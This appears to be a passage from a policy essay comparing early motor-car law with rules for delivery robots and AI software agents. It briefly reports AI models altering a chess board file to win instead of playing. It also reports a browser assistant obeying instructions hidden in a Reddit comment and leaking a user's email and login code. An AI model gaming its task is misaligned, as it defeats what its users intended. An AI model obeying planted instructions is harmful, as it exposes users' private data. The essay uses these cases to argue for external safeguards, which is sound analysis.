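| True injury rate | Chance of loosening within 20 months | Chance of tightening in the first four months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per 1,000,000 miles | 93 percent | Below 0.1 percent |
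| 1 per 300,000 miles | 57 percent | Below 0.1 percent |
| 1 per 100,000 miles | 7 percent | 2 percent |
| 5 per 100,000 miles | Almost none | 73 percent |

Operators whose robots are three times safer than the city's standard would still have a 43 percent chance of being refused a larger fleet, which would hurt them and their customers. The city could lower that chance by accepting more injuries before it refuses to loosen the limit, but it would then also approve dangerous robots more often. The one renewal gives safe but unlucky operators another year to collect miles.

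What lapses also determines who loses out if the council does nothing. Under this clause the operators lose their permits, so they have a strong reason to produce good data and ask for a decision. But a hostile council could remove the robots by not voting. If the limits on the robots lapsed instead, inaction would favour the operators, and they might try to delay the vote. A city that wants to avoid both results could require the council to vote on the department's recommendation by a fixed date, such as 31 January 2029.

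Keeping the identification and insurance duties in a separate ordinance avoids the difficulty MPs faced with the Motor Car Act. Council members can let the permits lapse without ending those duties, which would still matter if robots came back.

The limit on renewals is harder to enforce, because a council can usually repeal its own rules. A later council could delete paragraph 7 and extend the permits as part of a long list of other business. The limit would be stronger in the city's charter, if only the voters can amend it, or in a state law that binds the council. If neither is possible, members who want a bulk renewal must still repeal paragraph 7's ban on it first, in a public vote.

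## How AI agents differ from early cars

The delivery robot clause gives a city two years to collect evidence, which is reasonable for machines built one at a time. Software agents can spread much faster. They also differ from cars in other ways, some of which favour stricter rules and others lighter ones.

### Copying and the speed of adoption

Cars spread over decades because a factory had to build each one and a buyer had to pay for it. The American totals come from FHWA's *State Motor Vehicle Registrations, by Years, 1900* (1997).

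| Year | Registered cars in the United States | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 8,000 | |
| 1910 | 458,377 | 57-fold |
| 1920 | 8,131,522 | 18-fold |
| 1930 | 23,034,753 | 3-fold |

Nobody registers software agents, so the nearest measure is the web traffic they generate. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports a finding by the security firm HUMAN Security that traffic from agents that take actions, such as clicking links and filling in forms, grew 7,851 percent in a year. Cloudflare estimated that agent traffic grew about 1,700 percent, according to DeveloperZine's *AIエージェント向けのWebと実行環境は、人間向けと何が違うのか*. These are increases of about 80-fold and 18-fold in one year. Starting from 1900, American car registrations took about eleven years to grow 80-fold and about seven years to grow 18-fold.

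The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference. One person's agent can generate a great deal of traffic, so the number of users may have grown more slowly than traffic. Agent traffic also started from almost nothing, and *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* (2026) reports that it was still a tiny percentage of all traffic in 2025. Growth has been uneven too. Agent traffic fell in May 2026, according to PPC Land's *AI agent traffic dips in May but blocking rates keep climbing*, then rose 27 percent in August, according to HUMAN Security's *State of Agentic Traffic* (2026).

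Even the slower estimated growth would be a problem for a fixed-term rule. Britain's Motor Car Act was meant to last three years, during which the number of American cars roughly tripled. Traffic that grows 18-fold in a year triples in less than five months. A legislature cannot renew a law that often, but it could tie reviews to use instead of the calendar, for example by requiring officials to review a rule whenever the number of payments that agents make has tripled.

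Copying can also make a rule harder to reverse. A company that runs an agent on its own servers can stop every copy at once, but people who have downloaded a model can keep running it after the developer withdraws it. A drafter therefore has more reason to be strict before a model is released for download than before one is released only on the company's servers.

### Updates that reach every copy

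Improvements to cars reached the road slowly. When makers began fitting brakes to all four wheels in the 1920s, owners of older cars kept their weaker brakes until they bought another car. By contrast, a company can update a fleet of driverless taxis or a software agent in a day. This favours lighter rules, because a regulator can order a correction and expect every copy to receive it.

But a software update may not fix the fault it was meant to correct. Austin's schools reported that Waymo's cars were still illegally passing school buses after the company had updated their software. An update can also introduce a fault everywhere at once. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company withdrew it after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand.

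A rule could require companies to try an update on a few copies of an agent first. Suppose an agent's copies perform a million tasks a day, and an update causes harm once in 10,000 tasks. If every copy receives the update and the company takes six hours to notice the fault, it causes about 25 cases of harm. If only 1 percent of copies run the update for the first day, it causes one case on average that day, and there is a 63 percent chance that at least one case occurs before the other copies receive the update.

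The same delay is harmful when an update corrects a fault, because 99 percent of copies keep the fault for another day. A rule requiring gradual updates would need an exception for urgent corrections.

### Agents that cross borders

The canton of Graubünden could enforce its ban on cars because a car could break it only by being on the canton's roads. A software agent might run on a server in one country, act for a user in a second and buy from a shop in a third. A city that banned such agents would have trouble finding them, so speed limits and closed streets have no good local equivalent for software.

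In 1909, more than fifteen years after petrol cars went on sale, European governments agreed in Paris to recognise one another's certificates for cars and drivers. AI agents have crossed borders from the start, so governments have had no similar period in which local rules would be enough.

One solution is to put duties on people within reach of the law. For example, Hadfield proposes a register of AI models, under which local businesses could lawfully buy a foreign developer's model only after the developer had registered. But this makes local businesses work to control a risk that others created.

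### Machines and companies that respond to the rule

With early cars, only the motorists looked for ways around the law. An AI agent interprets its instructions and sometimes satisfies them in a way nobody wanted. In 2025 Palisade Research told AI models to win against a strong chess program, and some altered the file recording the pieces' positions instead of playing better moves. An agent with a $500 limit on each purchase might similarly split a $900 order in two.

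Outsiders can also take control of an agent, which they could not do to a car in 1903. In August 2025 engineers at Brave, which makes a competing browser, hid instructions in a Reddit comment. When a user asked Perplexity's Comet browser to summarise the page, its assistant followed those instructions and revealed the user's email address and a login code. The user had not been careless, and Perplexity had not intended the result.

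Both examples are reasons to prefer limits that operate outside the agent. If a bank refuses to pay out more than $500 in a day, the limit holds even if the agent misunderstands it or has been misled. But some rules could be easier for agents to follow than for motorists. A motorist had to notice a sign, whereas an agent can check the current rules before each action if the government publishes them in a form software can read.

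Companies can adapt their designs to the law as well. In Amazon's suit against Perplexity, the appeals court's reasoning depended on how Perplexity's browser worked. Its assistant ran on the user's computer and sent screenshots to Perplexity, whose servers never contacted Amazon's directly. *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, advises companies to avoid direct connections between their servers and the sites their agents visit. Rijo's *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (2026) points out that Amazon can still set terms of service. The court also left other kinds of lawsuit open.

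Two agents could therefore place the same order on the same site but have different legal positions because one runs on a laptop and the other on a company's server. Drafters can avoid this by regulating what an agent does to outsiders rather than its technical design, which companies can change fairly easily.

### Harms that are hard to see

A car accident happened in one place and usually left a victim who knew about it, so officials could have counted accidents properly, though for decades they did not. Some harms from AI agents are much harder to notice. If agents mislead a million sellers into accepting $2 less each, the sellers lose $2 million in total, but few will complain and none has much reason to sue.

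Copies of one model also tend to make the same choices. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Amine Allouah and colleagues (2025) had shopping agents choose among products in a mock online store. The agents often concentrated on a few products and ignored others, and a model update could sharply change which products they preferred. After such an update, a small manufacturer could lose most of its orders overnight, even if each agent's choice was reasonable.

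Complaints are a poor way to find such harms, so regulators would need to compare large samples of agents' transactions with similar transactions by people. This is a reason to start the reporting duties early, but it is not enough on its own to justify strict limits on what agents may do.

### Records that early cars never kept

In 1903 a court often had only a constable's stopwatch and the driver's word as evidence. A driverless car records its sensor data and its software's decisions, and a company can keep a similar record of every page an agent opened and every message it sent. If investigators can reconstruct what happened, the law can replace some advance restrictions with penalties after the event.

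However, the company usually controls these records. After the 2023 accident in San Francisco, California's DMV said that Cruise had first shown it a video that ended before the car dragged the pedestrian. Cruise later admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators and paid a $500,000 fine. In the Florida case against Tesla, the company said it could not find the crash data, so the victims' lawyers hired a specialist to recover it from the car.

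A website's records are much less informative than those of the company running the agent. According to PPC Land, 40 views of a product by one price-comparison agent can look the same as 40 visits by people. A legislature that wants to rely on penalties therefore has to require the company to keep its records for a set time and give investigators access to them. It also has to protect users, whose private messages and purchases are in the same records.

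### How American pedestrians lost the street

New machines can change what the law expects of everyone else. According to *Street Rivals* (Norton, 2007), most Americans in 1910 thought city streets were for everyone, including children at play. If someone drove faster than a horse and hurt a pedestrian, people generally blamed the driver.

Early laws mostly treated cars as a danger. In 1906 the median state speed limit in cities was 10 mph. In 1921 an Illinois judge struck down a Joliet rule that made pedestrians use crosswalks or cross at right angles. Two thirds of the police chiefs in one survey wanted cities to require speed governors on cars. Norton's *When Cities Treated Cars as Dangerous Intruders* reports that a New York judge called driving a privilege the state could withdraw.

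The motor industry easily won the 1923 vote on governors in Cincinnati, but the petition had frightened it. Its leaders concluded that they had to change what people thought a street was for. One of their tools was the word "jaywalker", from "jay", an insult for an unsophisticated person from the country. Motor clubs applied it to people who crossed in the middle of a block. During a safety week in Grand Rapids, Michigan, Boy Scouts gave jaywalkers cards explaining that the habit had been acceptable in the days of horses but was now dangerous.

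In 1924 the industry's trade association also began compiling accident statistics. It gave newspapers forms for reporting accidents, used the completed forms to decide who was to blame, and sent its conclusions back to the newspapers. Before the first forms came back, one of its leaders, George Graham, had already announced that pedestrians caused most accidents.

Los Angeles put the new view into law in January 1925 with an ordinance that other cities copied. A traffic commission dominated by motoring groups had hired the man who drafted it. Pedestrians downtown had to keep to the crosswalks and obey the signals. In return, they could stop traffic by raising a hand where there was no signal, but they rarely did because they didn't trust drivers to stop. Police mostly whistled at offenders instead of arresting them. Onlookers' laughter was an effective punishment, and without an arrest no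 judge could question the ordinance.

Norton shows clearly who campaigned for the change, but it is harder to tell how much the campaign caused it. The number of American cars nearly tripled in the 1920s, and fear of them was enough to keep many people out of the road. The historian Scott Bottles, whom Norton disputes, thinks people in Los Angeles chose to make room for cars because they preferred to drive. Crossing rules may also have saved lives, though traffic was growing too fast for a simple comparison to be useful.

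Still, the shift was not inevitable, since Britain never made jaywalking a general offence and its pedestrian crossings gave priority to people on foot. Howell argued that bystanders need to learn how to behave around a new machine. In Los Angeles, the people who sold and drove cars largely decided what bystanders had to learn. Until 2023, police in California could still stop someone simply for crossing an empty street in the wrong place.

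### Websites that admit or block agents

Website owners are now making similar adjustments. Cloudflare listed 14 problems that agents create and argued that nearly all of them fall on websites (Rijo, 2026, *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*). A shop may have to pay when a customer disputes an agent's purchase, and a publisher earns nothing from advertisements when an agent reads an article. If many customers use the same agent, a site may be unable to tell them apart, so blocking one abuser can also block the agent's other users.

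Cloudflare's solution is to give each account that uses a shared agent its own code, so a site can block one account and admit the others. Its customers can also block some agents only on pages with advertisements, and Cloudflare offers tools that charge agents for access (*The Internet has a second audience*, 2026). These measures may well be useful, but Cloudflare sells such services and benefits if every site thinks it needs them.

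*Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* (Parvez, 2026) reports that some sites block agents for security or commercial reasons, while others block them by accident, mistaking them for programs that copy content. These defences also affect people, and Osmonbekov reports a University of Bamberg study in which bot detectors wrongly obstructed 7 to 15 percent of real traffic. Someone who never uses an agent may therefore have to solve more puzzles to prove that they are human.

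Other sites are opening up to agents. Cloudflare (2026) announced in October that almost 100,000 shop domains run by Commerce.com had received tools that let agents shop there. The companies turned the tools on across every store at once but left each merchant in control. Many small merchants will probably keep the default setting. Cloudflare's *Building an open Agentic Internet* warns that a business agents cannot find is "effectively offline" for the customers who use them. American car dealers made much the same argument in the 1920s when they told city people that the automobile was here to stay.

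Websites have more power than pedestrians had, because they can refuse agents or charge them. Cloudflare argues that refusal will stop working once agents account for most traffic, but that has not happened yet. By Cloudflare's count, bots made 57.5 percent of web page requests in June 2026, but that figure includes the crawlers that collect pages for search engines and AI training.

Lawmakers can decide who pays for these adjustments before the companies settle this among themselves. For example, a law could require the company that runs an agent to refund the shop when the agent buys the wrong thing. The history of the accident forms also gives governments a reason to collect their own figures on agents, since most current figures come from companies that sell protection against bots.

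### The case for earlier and stricter rules

Supporters of early rules can argue that agents may become part of ordinary business before a slow legislature acts. By 1930 American drivers had won priority on the streets, and cities spent the next four decades rebuilding around them. A rule that would have been easy to impose in 1910 was by then very difficult to impose. Companies that redesign their online shops for agents may similarly oppose later limits on agents.

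Governments also know less about AI than they could have known about cars. Hadfield notes that anyone can buy a car, take it apart and crash it, whereas the most advanced AI models are mostly inside private companies. Outside researchers cannot afford to build their own. This lack of knowledge is a strong argument for making companies disclose information early, but a weaker one for detailed restrictions, because a government that knows little about a machine may restrict the wrong thing, as Parliament did when it applied rules for heavy engines to a tricycle.

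The case for strict rules assumes that agents will keep spreading quickly and that their harms will be serious or hard to undo. The first assumption is uncertain. The research firm PitchBook estimates that agents do only about 1 percent of the work that could plausibly go to them, according to Osmonbekov. Its analyst Rudy Yang thinks that unsolved problems with payments and liability are holding agents back. If he is right, clear rules might speed up adoption, as the Locomotive Act of 1861 did for steam vehicles.

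### The case for lighter and faster-changing rules

Supporters of lighter rules can point out that companies can correct agents quickly and that good records make it easier to punish misconduct afterwards. A detailed rule may also be out of date before it takes effect. If a legislature regulates how today's agents connect to websites, for instance, companies may change the design within months.

Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, have proposed "regulatory markets" to deal with this. The government would set the result it wants, such as an accident rate below that of human drivers. It would then license several private regulators, and each AI company would choose one and follow its technical requirements. The regulators could change these requirements much faster than a legislature, but would have to keep showing the government that their methods achieved the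 result.

This works best where the government can measure the result, as it can with road accidents but not yet with bargaining. AI companies might also look for a lenient regulator, just as they might look for a lenient private certifier.

The lighter approach relies on regulators getting accurate records and on someone being able to repair the harm. A shop can cancel a mistaken order, but nobody can undo the disclosure of a private medical record. Regulators can therefore reasonably let agents order goods under light rules and be stricter about which agents may handle medical records, even if the same model powers both.

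### Robots and software agents

Most of these differences apply much more strongly to software agents than to robots.

| | Robots and driverless cars | Software agents |
|---|---|---|
| Adding one more | Someone has to build it | Takes a little more computing time |
| Location | On a street that local police can reach | Possibly on a server abroad |
| What bystanders notice | A machine without a driver | Often nothing unusual |
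| Typical harms | Injuries, damage and blocked roads | Lost money, deception and leaked information |
| Measure of use | Miles driven | No agreed unit |

A drafter of rules for robots can copy much of what motor law did about speed, number plates, insurance and where vehicles could go. The main difference is that one company's robots share software and may fail together, whereas early cars broke down one at a time. The San Francisco power cut, for example, affected Waymo cars across the city at once. A city therefore needs to know how many robots could stop at the same moment and how quickly the company could clear them from the road.

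The motor laws that made a person answerable, such as the owner's duty to identify the driver and the duty to carry insurance, are useful precedents for software agents. Rules that relied on a constable seeing the vehicle are much less useful. When an agent spends money, a bank can do some of the constable's work because every payment passes through it. Nobody is in the same position when an agent only sends messages, so the motor laws help least with agents that deceive or harass people without buying anything.
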